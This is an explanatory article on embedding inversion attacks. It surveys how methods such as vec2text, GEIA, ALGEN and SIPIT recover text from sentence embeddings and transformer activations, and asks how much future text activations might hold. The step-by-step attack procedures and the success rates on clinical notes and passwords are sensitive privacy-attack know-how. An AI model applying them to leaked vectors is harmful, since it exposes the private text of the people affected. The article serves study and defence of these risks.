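# Embedding inversion attacks and how much future text a language model's activations could contain

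## Vectors, past text and future text

An embedding inversion attack reconstructs a text from a vector, a list of numbers that a language model computed from that text. Companies keep such vectors in large databases so that software can search documents by meaning. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 92% of one set of short passages word for word from their vectors. At least for short texts, this result contradicts the common assumption that a vector keeps the meaning of a passage but drops its wording, so nobody could get the passage back. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) describe this assumption behind vector databases in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*.

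Their result is also relevant to text that a model has not written yet. A language model computes vectors at every step as it writes an answer. If one vector can contain a whole input passage, perhaps it can also contain a good part of the passage the model is about to write. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode upcoming paragraphs from a model's internal vectors, partly hoping to find better ways to monitor such models.

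### How a language model computes and writes text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 at the next step, so the text continues with "all the" about one time in three (0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34).

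The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. In the limit, as the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output.

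Most large language models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. They usually have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook. A transformer first assigns a vector to each token and then updates these vectors layer by layer. The vector at one token position after one layer is called an activation, or state. Its length is the same at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives this length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

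A layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it:

state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel between layers, since whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, and attention moves information between positions. For each position, attention computes weights over the positions available there and adds up information from them in proportion to the weights.

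Which positions are available matters a great deal here. In the models that write text, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, attention at a given position draws on that position and the earlier ones only. The usual name for this is causal attention. Jurafsky and Martin have a pair of sentences that makes the consequence easy to see:

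- The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired.
- The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the chicken, and in the second it refers to the road. A model with causal attention computes the state at "it" without access to "tired" or "wide". The eight words up to and including "it" are the same in both sentences, so the states at "it" are the same in every layer.

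After the last layer, the model computes probabilities for the next token using only the state at the final position. Attention could add information from earlier positions to that state at each layer.

### What an attacker might hold

Papers on inversion start from quite different objects, and a success rate means little until one knows which.

The best-known attacks start from a sentence embedding, a single vector that represents a whole passage. Developers train embedding models to give passages with similar meanings nearby vectors. A model's vectors all have the same length, whether the passage is a phrase or a page. The three embedding models that Elaasar and Lopes tested produce vectors of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. Many embedding models produce the single vector by pooling the vectors of the individual tokens, for instance by averaging them. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings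 via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) attributes the difficulty of recovering the text to pooling, which can give different texts the same or nearly the same vector.

An attacker might instead hold the activations at every token position of some layer. The amount of data then grows with the text. If each state has 4,000 numbers, a 100-token prompt produces 400,000 numbers per layer, with a separate vector for each token. Recovery should be easier than from a single vector, because the text has not been compressed to a fixed size.

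The remaining case is the state at the last token alone, which in the same model is 4,000 numbers however long the prompt is. It is similar in size to a sentence embedding, but training shaped it to help predict the next token rather than to summarise the passage. The model also doesn't have to pack the whole passage into this state, because attention can go back to the earlier positions at the next step. Even so, *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) recovered roughly half of the tokens in 16-token sequences from this one vector.

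Activations can contain future text only if the model generates text. An embedding model converts a finished passage into a vector and generates no text. The 92% figure comes from sentence embeddings, so it is at best indirect evidence about what a generative model's activations contain just before it writes.

### Two tasks for one vector

Suppose a model has processed the text "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", and someone gives a copy of its last-token state to a decoder, a second program that turns vectors into text.

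The decoder might try to recover those eight words, which is called inversion. This task has one right answer, fixed before the vector existed. Morris and colleagues point out that with sentence embeddings, an attacker can check a guess by running it through the embedding model and comparing the result with the target vector. Two different texts so rarely share a vector that an exact match is enough to confirm the guess.

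The decoder might instead try to predict the words after "it". There may be no right answer yet, because the model could continue with "was too tired", "was too wide" or something about a fox, and the program has not yet made its random draws. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that the state at "it" might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. A perfect decoder could show how likely each continuation was, but not which one the model would write. The uncertainty grows quickly with length. If every token in a ten-token continuation had a probability of 0.77, the model would write that exact continuation about 7% of the time.

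At a temperature near zero, the past text and the model's weights determine the future text. Anyone who recovered the full input and had a copy of the model could run it to get the continuation, even if the original vector held no trace of it. A weaker version of the same problem can occur at any temperature. A decoder that has recovered "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" can predict "was too" from common patterns in English. A correct prediction alone is therefore weak evidence that the model had a plan, meaning content about later text that it has already computed and that influences its later output.

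Success at recovering past text is some evidence about how much future text a decoder could recover, because it shows how much text a vector can hold. If a decoder can extract 32 tokens of past text from a vector, the vector has room for 32 tokens, and nothing about vectors reserves that room for the past. However, the vector may not contain that much future text. Past text is much easier to recover because the model has received every token of it, while some of the future text depends on random sampling that hasn't happened yet.

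### Scoring a reconstruction

Any answer also depends on what counts as recovery, because the usual scores can differ widely for the same output. For example, if the original is "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", one decoder might return "The hen was too tired to cross the road", which keeps the topic and the reason but loses most of the wording. Another might return the original with "wide" in place of "tired". The scores below treat words as tokens and ignore capitalization.

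| Score (0–100) | "The hen was too tired to cross the road" | "… because it was too wide" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0 | 89 |
| Token F1 | 67 | 90 |
| ROUGE-1 | 64 | 91 |

Exact match is the share of reconstructions identical to the original, though papers vary in what they ignore. Elaasar and Lopes ignore case and strip whitespace, while *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) removes punctuation before comparing.

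BLEU rewards runs of words in the right order. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the fraction of the reconstruction's runs that also occur in the original. The score is the geometric mean of these four fractions, with a penalty if the reconstruction is too short. The "wide" version has fractions of 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8. Their product is 7/11, whose fourth root is 0.89. The hen version has fractions of 7/9, 4/8, 2/7 and 0/6. The last is zero because the hen version shares no run of four words with the original, and this makes the whole score zero. Papers that report BLEU for a whole test set often pool the counts over all the sentences first, which reduces this effect.

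Token F1 ignores order. Morris and colleagues' version compares the set of distinct tokens in the reconstruction with the set in the original. The hen sentence has eight distinct words, and six of them are among the original's ten. Precision is therefore 6/8 and recall 6/10, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. ROUGE-1, in its recall form, is the share of the original's words that reappear, counting repeats, which is 7 of 11 for the hen sentence. Some papers report an F1 version of ROUGE-1 instead. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. It is stricter than token F1 but less strict than BLEU, and the hen sentence scores 40 out of 100 on it.

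Both reconstructions score zero on exact match, and the "wide" version, which has the reason wrong, scores higher on all the other word-based measures. This happens with real attacks as well. Morris and colleagues recovered most of the medical wording in a doctor's note but reconstructed the surname Arntson as Arpson. Someone trying to identify the patient might find that less useful than a loose paraphrase with the correct name.

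Embedding similarity is meant to measure meaning directly. An embedding model turns both texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. The hen's score can't be worked out by hand because it depends on the embedding model, but published averages give some idea. The first guesses from Morris and colleagues' system, before any corrections, had an average token F1 of 67, the same as the hen's. Their average cosine similarity to the target was 0.91, but none was an exact match. An older method that recovers only an unordered bag of words got a cosine of 0.70 on the same test with a BLEU of 0.3, so a text can have a fairly high cosine with almost no correct wording.

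The spread is just as wide within a single experiment in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*. For one attack on a 220-million-parameter embedding model, the reconstructions score 91 on embedding similarity, 67 on ROUGE-1, 58 on F1 and 20 on BLEU, and 18% of them match the original text exactly. Elaasar and Lopes report a similar gap with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token using a language model's vectors for each token in context. For one embedding model, reconstructions of Wikipedia passages had a BERTScore of 87.4 and an exact-match rate of 9.0%. They did not test their decoder with a shuffled embedding or with none, so it is hard to know how much of the 87.4 came from the target vector and how much from the decoder's general ability to generate English.

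For future text, exact match is close to useless, because the model itself would not reproduce its own text exactly. Pochinkov and colleagues gave a model the entire preceding text and had it write the next paragraph again at a temperature of 0.3. The new paragraph had an average cosine similarity of only 0.82 to the first one. A paragraph generated from a blank prompt scored 0.20. A future-text decoder that scores 0.55 is therefore more than halfway from the no-context score to the full-context score, whereas 0.55 would be a poor result for an inversion attack.

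## Recovering text from sentence embeddings

### From sets of words to whole sentences

The first attacks on sentence embeddings ignored word order. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover only the set of words in a sentence. Their attacker can run the embedding model but can't see inside it. The attacker embeds 200,000 ordinary sentences and uses the results to train a classifier that predicts which words in the vocabulary a sentence contained, given its vector. On vectors from BERT, a language model released in 2018, 90% of the words the classifier picked were correct, but it found only 37% of the words in the sentence. A second version, which picks words one at a time and takes account of those already picked, found 59% of the words, and 60% of its picks were correct. Across four embedding models, this version's F1 ranged from 55 to 74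 out of 100.

The same paper also tests an attacker who has the model's weights and adjusts a trial sentence until its embedding matches the target. On BERT, this attack scored an F1 below 1 out of 100. Song and Raghunathan then added a step that used a linear map to estimate the average of BERT's input word vectors from the embedding, and searched for a small set of words that would produce that average. This raised the F1 to 50 on the same kind of embeddings. A score near zero can therefore result from a weak decoder even when the embedding contains the information, and the same applies to negative results about future text.

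Even a perfectly recovered set of words doesn't include their order. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* gives the example of "Alice likes Bob", which has the same words as "Bob likes Alice". In its experiments, the word-set attacks also returned mostly common words with little content. The paper instead proposes GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), which trains a language model to write out the sentence. GEIA resizes the embedding with a single layer and places it at the start of the language model's input, where the vector of a first token would normally go. The model learns to generate the original sentence from there, one token at a time.

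On chat messages of about 12 words, GEIA had a token F1 of 53 to 63 across five embedding models, compared with 36 to 41 for the better of the two word-set methods. The gap was much smaller on Wikipedia sentences of about 18 words, where GEIA scored 34 to 37 and the better word-set method scored 30 to 34. GEIA generates each sentence in one pass without checking it against the vector, so a wrong word near the beginning is not corrected and can cause more errors later in the sentence.

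### How vec2text corrects its guesses

Vec2text, the method behind the 92% figure, adds this check. The attacker needs a large set of texts with their vectors for training, and must be able to query the embedding model during the attack. Morris and colleagues trained two models of about 235 million parameters each, an inverter and a corrector. The attack then goes through these steps:

1. The inverter turns the target vector into a first guess. A small network expands the vector into 16 vectors, which the inverter reads as if they were tokens.
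2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model to get its vector.
3. The attacker compares this vector with the target. If the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original text.
4. Otherwise, the corrector receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a new version.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, for up to 50 rounds in the main experiments.

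One of the paper's examples is a sentence from Wikipedia about the German artist Nabo Gass. The name was right from the start, and the other details changed as follows:

| Round | Cosine similarity | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first guess) | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist |
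| 4 (correct) | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist |

In round 2 the similarity is already 0.99, but the day and the town are wrong. Details like these depend on very small differences between vectors, so a system that stops when the vectors are very similar will often get them wrong.

The corrector can also make a bad revision and get stuck. Vec2text reduces this risk with beam search, which keeps several versions of the text after each round. If the attacker keeps *b* versions, the corrector produces *b* revisions of each. The attacker embeds all *b*² revisions and keeps the *b* closest to the target embedding. The largest *b* Morris and colleagues tried was 8, which requires up to 64 queries per round, or about 3,200 over 50 rounds, for one short passage. In their main test, beam search raised the exact-match rate from 41% to 92%.

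To find out how much the queries contribute, Morris and colleagues trained another corrector that never receives the vector of its own guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, it had recovered 4.2% of the passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. The first guess made little difference. After 20 rounds, the normal corrector had recovered 50.0% of passages exactly when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. Most of vec2text's exact recovery therefore comes from testing guesses against the embedding model rather than from a single reading of the vector.

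### The original rates and a replication

The 92% figure is for Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and embedded with GTR-base, an open model. Morris and colleagues also attacked text-embedding-ada-002, then a leading commercial model from OpenAI, using passages from web pages. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released.

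| Embedding model and text | Average length in tokens | Exact match, 2023 | Exact match, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| ada-002, web passages | 32 | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| ada-002, web passages | 81 | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Two of the three results replicated almost perfectly. The middle one was much worse because the inverter for short ada-002 passages was never public, so Seputis and colleagues had to use one that Morris and colleagues had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. The vectors contained as much information as before, but this inverter worked poorly on texts much shorter than those it was usually trained on, for reasons Seputis and colleagues could not fully explain.

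The replication matched the original results less consistently on unfamiliar kinds of text. For short questions from Quora, the BLEU score was 95.1 in the replication and 95.5 in the original. The replication scored much lower on biomedical abstracts (8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original) and on Wikipedia passages of about 95 tokens (14.7, compared with 32.7). Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used different versions of the trained models, and they found from the logs that some of the original scores came from as few as 90 texts.

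Another test used leaked passwords, which are useful because a decoder can't easily guess them from its knowledge of English. The ada-002 attack recovered exactly 36% of the easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, some of which are nearly random strings. Sentence embeddings can evidently contain the exact spelling of some strings that have no meaning. The attack on GTR-base recovered none.

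### Attacks with weaker requirements

Vec2text needs millions of training texts and a new pair of trained models for every embedding model. Much of the later work is aimed at removing one of these two requirements.

ZSinvert, a method from 2025, needs no inverter trained for the particular embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes it as using an ordinary language model to write candidate texts and a search procedure to keep those whose vectors are closest to the target. The language model then paraphrases and corrects the best candidate, again guided by the target vector. The reported leakage rate on Enron emails is over 80%, but this measures whether information leaked, so it isn't comparable with vec2text's 92%. ZSinvert still has to query the embedding model, as does the method in *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which also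 works without training or leaked examples. The *Zero2Text* method uses the answers to its queries to learn, during the attack, how the unknown model's vectors correspond to those of a model the attacker owns.

An attacker who has a few leaked texts with their vectors can learn this correspondence in advance. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, first train a decoder for their own embedding model, using 150,000 public sentences. They then embed the leaked texts with their own model. Each text now has two vectors, *v* from the victim's model and *a* from the attacker's, and the method finds the matrix *W* that minimises

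Σ ‖*a* − *vW*‖²

over the leaked texts. This is ordinary linear regression. Multiplying any other stolen vector by *W* gives an estimate of the vector that the attacker's model would have produced, and the decoder turns this into text.

With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, depending on the victim's model. Vec2text scored below 20 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the same number of pairs. They also report partial success with a single pair, but that scored only about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. The decoder is the main limit on higher scores, since it reached only 54 on vectors from the attacker's own model, which need no translation. ALGEN thus recovers the gist and many of the words, but its wording is far less accurate than vec2text's at its best.

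Some attackers can't query the victim's model, for example because they have only a leaked database. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) assume that the leak includes 8,000 texts with their vectors. The attacker trains a substitute for the hidden model so that its vector for each leaked text is close to the real one and the similarities between texts also match. The attacker can then embed any number of new texts with the substitute and train a decoder on the results. ROUGE-L scores were between 10 and 22, compared with 5 to 15 for a decoder trained on the leaked pairs alone. At such scores, hardly any passage would be readable in its original form. In a test on clinical notes, however, the attack identified attributes such as age, sex and disease with 80% to 99% accuracy.

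*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker has even less. The attacker holds a large collection of vectors from an unknown model, but has no matching texts and cannot query the model. The paper's system, vec2vec, learns to translate the vectors into the space of a known model. It relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns, so that one arrangement can be fitted onto the other. Among 8,192 candidates, the translated vector was closest to the correct one at least 82% of the time on the kind of text used in training. On patient records, the rate ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the pair of models. Once translation succeeds, an attacker can recover text with a method such as ZSinvert, using the known model. Jha and colleagues scored the reconstructions by having another language model judge whether each revealed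 any information in the original.

The attacker may also be able to identify which model a search system uses. Raelijohn and colleagues send the system unusual queries, such as random strings of letters, and look at which documents it returns. They run the same queries through a list of candidate models and rule out any model that would have returned different documents. This method doesn't require access to any vectors, but the document collection must be public and the right model must be on the list.

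*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes another attack, which makes no queries after training, and reports token accuracies of 75% to 81% on three recent open embedding models. Even at 81% accuracy, only about one 32-token passage in a thousand would be entirely correct if the errors were independent.

### Commercial embedding models in 2026

For the commercial models that many databases now use, the most detailed results come from Elaasar and Lopes. They trained new vec2text models for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for mistral-embed from the French company Mistral, and for GTR-base as a reference. The training texts were about 8.8 million web passages, cut to at most 128 tokens. For the tests they collected 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, or perhaps 15 to 20 tokens of ordinary English. These are the exact-match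 rates:

| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The instructions are requests that people might type into a chatbot. Elaasar and Lopes picked out the health-related ones by searching for words such as "patient" and "symptom", so the 47.4% is not a rate for medical records. A language model wrote the paraphrases by rewording the general instructions.

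Text-embedding-3-small has the highest rate in every row and the longest vectors, with 1,536 numbers. The models differ in many other ways, so vector length may not explain the higher rates. GTR-base had a higher BLEU score than mistral-embed on the paraphrases (24.4 against 13.8) despite having shorter vectors.

Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from GTR-base vectors, whereas Elaasar and Lopes, using the same embedding model, recovered 9% of Wikipedia passages that were probably about half as long. The later attack was much weaker. It used at most five rounds of correction and no beam search, and it was trained on web passages of various lengths, whereas the earlier attack was trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages. A more thorough attack would probably achieve higher rates than those in the table. Each rate also comes from a single training run, so small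 differences between the models could be due to chance.

### Length, familiar text and matching rules

Short texts are easier to recover for two reasons. An exact match requires every token to be right, so the chance of an error grows with length. The vector also has a fixed size, so a longer text gets less capacity per token. The ada-002 results suggest that both effects matter. The exact-match rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens corresponds to about 98.5% accuracy per token, if errors are independent. At that accuracy, the attack should recover about 28% of 81-token passages exactly. The actual rate was 8%, so the accuracy per token must have fallen too. The attack still recovered most of the words in these longer passages, with a token F1 of 84.

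Familiar text is easier to recover because, when a vector leaves two wordings almost tied, the decoder tends to choose the one that was more common in its training data. For ordinary text from the same source, this is usually the right choice. The effect shows in clinical notes, which Morris and colleagues also cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base. The exact-match rate was 26%, compared with 92% for Wikipedia, although the attack still got 89% of the full names in the notes right. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have raised the rate for their health-related instructions, although they did not test this.

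A looser matching rule can raise the exact-match rate even when the reconstructions are the same. Elaasar and Lopes ignore case and don't report a rate for strict matching, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the Nabo Gass example, the third version lacks only a comma, so a rule that ignores punctuation would have counted an exact match one round earlier.

Any of these rates can include some lucky guesses by the decoder, particularly for short and formulaic texts. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* accounts for this with baselines in which GPT-2, an older language model, continues from the first token of the sentence without the embedding. The commercial models still need such a comparison. Guessing can explain very little of the recovery of nearly random passwords or long passages with unusual names.

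### Trained for meaning or for the next token

An embedding model learns from pairs of related texts, for instance a sentence and the one that follows it in a book. In the setup that Song and Raghunathan describe, the model has to pick out the true partner *b* of a sentence *a* from among many unrelated sentences:

P(*b* | *a*) = exp(*v*ₐ · *v*_b) / Σₓ exp(*v*ₐ · *v*ₓ)

Here *v*ₐ and *v*_b are the embeddings of the two sentences, and the sum runs over *b* and the unrelated sentences (800 in their own models). Training increases this probability, which depends only on the embeddings, so anything in a sentence that helps identify its partner has to be in its vector. Names, places and dates often help, which may be why so much exact detail survives even though the formula doesn't directly reward exact wording.

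A generative model learns to predict the next token. After "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the state at "it" has to support a good prediction of the next word, and that prediction would be much the same if the sentence were about a duck. The last-token state might therefore contain much less of the passage than an embedding of the same size, or it might contain more about what comes next. Results for embeddings can't show whether either is true.

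The training objective may matter less than this suggests. BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT were trained mostly to fill in missing words, and Song and Raghunathan used the average of their token vectors as an embedding. They recovered words about as well from these averages (F1 scores of 60 and 74) as from two models they had trained on sentence pairs (55 and 63). But the average includes the vector at each word's own position, where that word is presumably easiest to find, while a last-token state is the vector at only one position.

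Vec2text also relies on embedding its guesses and comparing them with the target vector. A continuation can't be tested this way, because the model computed the state before it wrote any of the continuation. A fairer comparison for future text is vec2text without queries to the embedding model, which recovered 4.2% of 32-token passages exactly, or its first guesses, which recovered none exactly.

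## Recovering a prompt from the activations at every position

### Different prompts give different states

One might expect a model to end up in the same last-token state whether it was a chicken or a duck that didn't cross the road. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. If *r*(*s*) is the last-token state for a prompt *s* after the final layer, then with probability one

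*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s*′)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The mathematical term for this property is injectivity. The probability comes from the random numbers that developers use as a model's starting weights, so the theorem covers nearly all models but can't certify a particular one.

The theorem can hold even though many parts of a transformer discard information. Normalization steps, for example, rescale vectors, so two arbitrary vectors that differ only in scale come out nearly the same. But the theorem covers only the vectors that a model computes from token sequences, and there are finitely many of these in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

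The proof has five steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights. The model combines its weights through additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations. This makes the function real-analytic, meaning that around any point it equals a convergent power series.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. On a flat surface, such a set could be a thin curve. It has no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on it.
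3. The distance between the two states isn't zero everywhere, and a single choice of weights is enough to show this. If the prompts differ in their last token, suitable weights pass that token's vector straight through to the end. If they differ earlier, as with the chicken and the duck, suitable weights make attention copy the first differing token to the last position.
4. The weights that give both prompts the same state therefore have measure zero, and random starting weights miss them with probability one. Since the number of possible pairs of prompts is finite, the starting weights miss the collisions for all pairs at once.
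5. A step of gradient descent, the usual training method, is also a real-analytic function of the weights. It can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore doesn't move the weights into a collision, however many steps it takes.

The proof assumes causal attention, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the activation functions, which the feed-forward part of each layer applies to its numbers, are smooth. ReLU, an older activation function, isn't smooth because it has a corner at zero, but all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth ones. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same input vector. The theorem also doesn't cover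 quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to a coarse grid.

### What rounding does to the theorem

Rounding is the most serious objection, since every computer rounds numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to the last-token state at every layer, but points out that it holds only for numbers with unlimited precision. The weights a computer can represent form a finite grid, which itself has measure zero, so the argument that random weights avoid sets of measure zero no longer works. The proof also doesn't cover low-precision training or gradient clipping, which caps the size of training steps.

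Counting shows that some long prompts must collide. A state in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some of these prompts must share a state. Almost all of them would be gibberish, though, so this is little evidence that prompts of ordinary text collide.

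*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes a more specific problem, which arises when a sequence is compared with a copy whose last token is repeated. As the sequences get longer, their last-token states get closer, until floating-point numbers can't represent the difference. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this result covers only the special case of a repeated last token. The result is also compatible with the injectivity theorem, which fixes a maximum length and doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states.

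In practice, different ordinary prompts seem to produce different last-token states. Nikolaou and colleagues compared these states for 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages and code, or about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end, much like the problem case in *Transformers need glasses!*.

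For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer. Von Strauss found that the vectors also get longer with depth, and that the separation stays roughly constant when divided by their average length, so the larger distances don't mean that deep layers separate prompts better.

In a test closer to the chicken and duck example, Nikolaou and colleagues ended 10,000 different Wikipedia openings with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" in every case, but Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer states at the last token were still at least 6.2 apart. The last-token state therefore depends on the opening even when the next token doesn't. This doesn't show that anyone could read the opening from that state, because a real difference between two vectors can still be very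 hard to decode.

Much coarser rounding does cause collisions. Von Strauss took the finished states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rounded every number in them. With 8 bits per number there were no collisions, but with 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. A short calculation gives a safe level of rounding. If the grid has spacing *δ*, rounding moves each number by at most *δ*/2, and so moves a vector of *d* numbers by at most √*d* · *δ*/2. Two vectors at a distance *m* can't merge if each moves by less than *m*/2. Rounding is therefore safe whenever

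*δ* < *m*/√*d*

where *m* is the smallest distance between any two states. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the spacing has to be less than 1/64 of that distance.

Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the model's weights. A model with rounded weights can still compute its activations at a higher precision, so the two results don't conflict.

### Testing one token at a time

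The theorem shows that no other prompt produces the same last-token state, but it gives no practical way to find the prompt. Trying every possible prompt takes too much computation even for short texts. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by using the states at all positions of one layer. With causal attention, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so an attacker with the model's weights can recover the prompt from left to right.

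Suppose a model knows only the words "stop", "go" and "wait", and its states have just two numbers. An attacker has obtained the states for a two-word prompt, (0.9, 0.2) at the first position and (0.4, 1.1) at the second. The attacker runs the model on possible beginnings and compares the results (the numbers are invented):

| Trial text | State at its last word | Leaked state at that position | Match? |
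|---|---|---|---|
| stop | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.9, 0.2) | no |
| go | (0.5, −0.3) | (0.9, 0.2) | no |
| wait | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | yes |
| wait stop | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 1.1) | no |
| wait go | (0.4, 1.1) | (0.4, 1.1) | yes |

The prompt is "wait go". Injectivity means only one word can match at each position, so the attacker doesn't need to try "wait wait".

The number of trials is at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size. The open model Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so recovering a 10-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, although there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of that length.

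SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it tests the most promising tokens first. It puts a trial vector in place of the unknown token, calculates how to change this vector to bring the resulting state closer to the leaked one, and then tests the real tokens whose input vectors are nearest to the adjusted vector. On Mistral-7B it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position on average, or roughly 60 tokens. The method still works when the leaked states are inaccurate, if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

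An attacker with only the last state, (0.4, 1.1) in the example, couldn't check the first word separately and would have to try whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

In the main test, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds, and an older gradient-based method recovered nothing. SIPIT also recovered every 10-token prompt tested on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It took about five times as long on Llama, which has a vocabulary four times as large.

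SIPIT works no better on familiar text than on random tokens, unlike the trained decoders used on sentence embeddings. Ten of the 100 prompts in the main test were random token sequences. In another test on GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all the 100-token prompts perfectly, taking an average of 107 seconds for random sequences and 129 to 146 seconds for ordinary sentences. The recovered text must therefore have come from the activations rather than from the decoder's knowledge of English.

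But SIPIT needs little information from each state. When it reaches a position, the attacker already knows all the earlier tokens, so the state there only has to distinguish between the possible tokens at that position. SIPIT could therefore recover a 100-token prompt perfectly even if each state contained little usable detail about the tokens before it.

### Why a search can fail when the information is there

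Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also recover prompts from left to right, using the last-layer states of GPT-2 small. Their method first adjusts the trial vector for up to a fixed number of steps, then tests the real tokens nearest to it, starting with the closest. It accepts the first token that reproduces the leaked state closely enough, or the nearest token if none does.

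On 10-token prompts from web pages, the exact-match rate was 66.9% with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position. It rose to 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps probably account for about half of it, because a separate test reached about 84% with up to 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates. Either way, the improvement came from a better search, since the attack used the same kind of states before and after.

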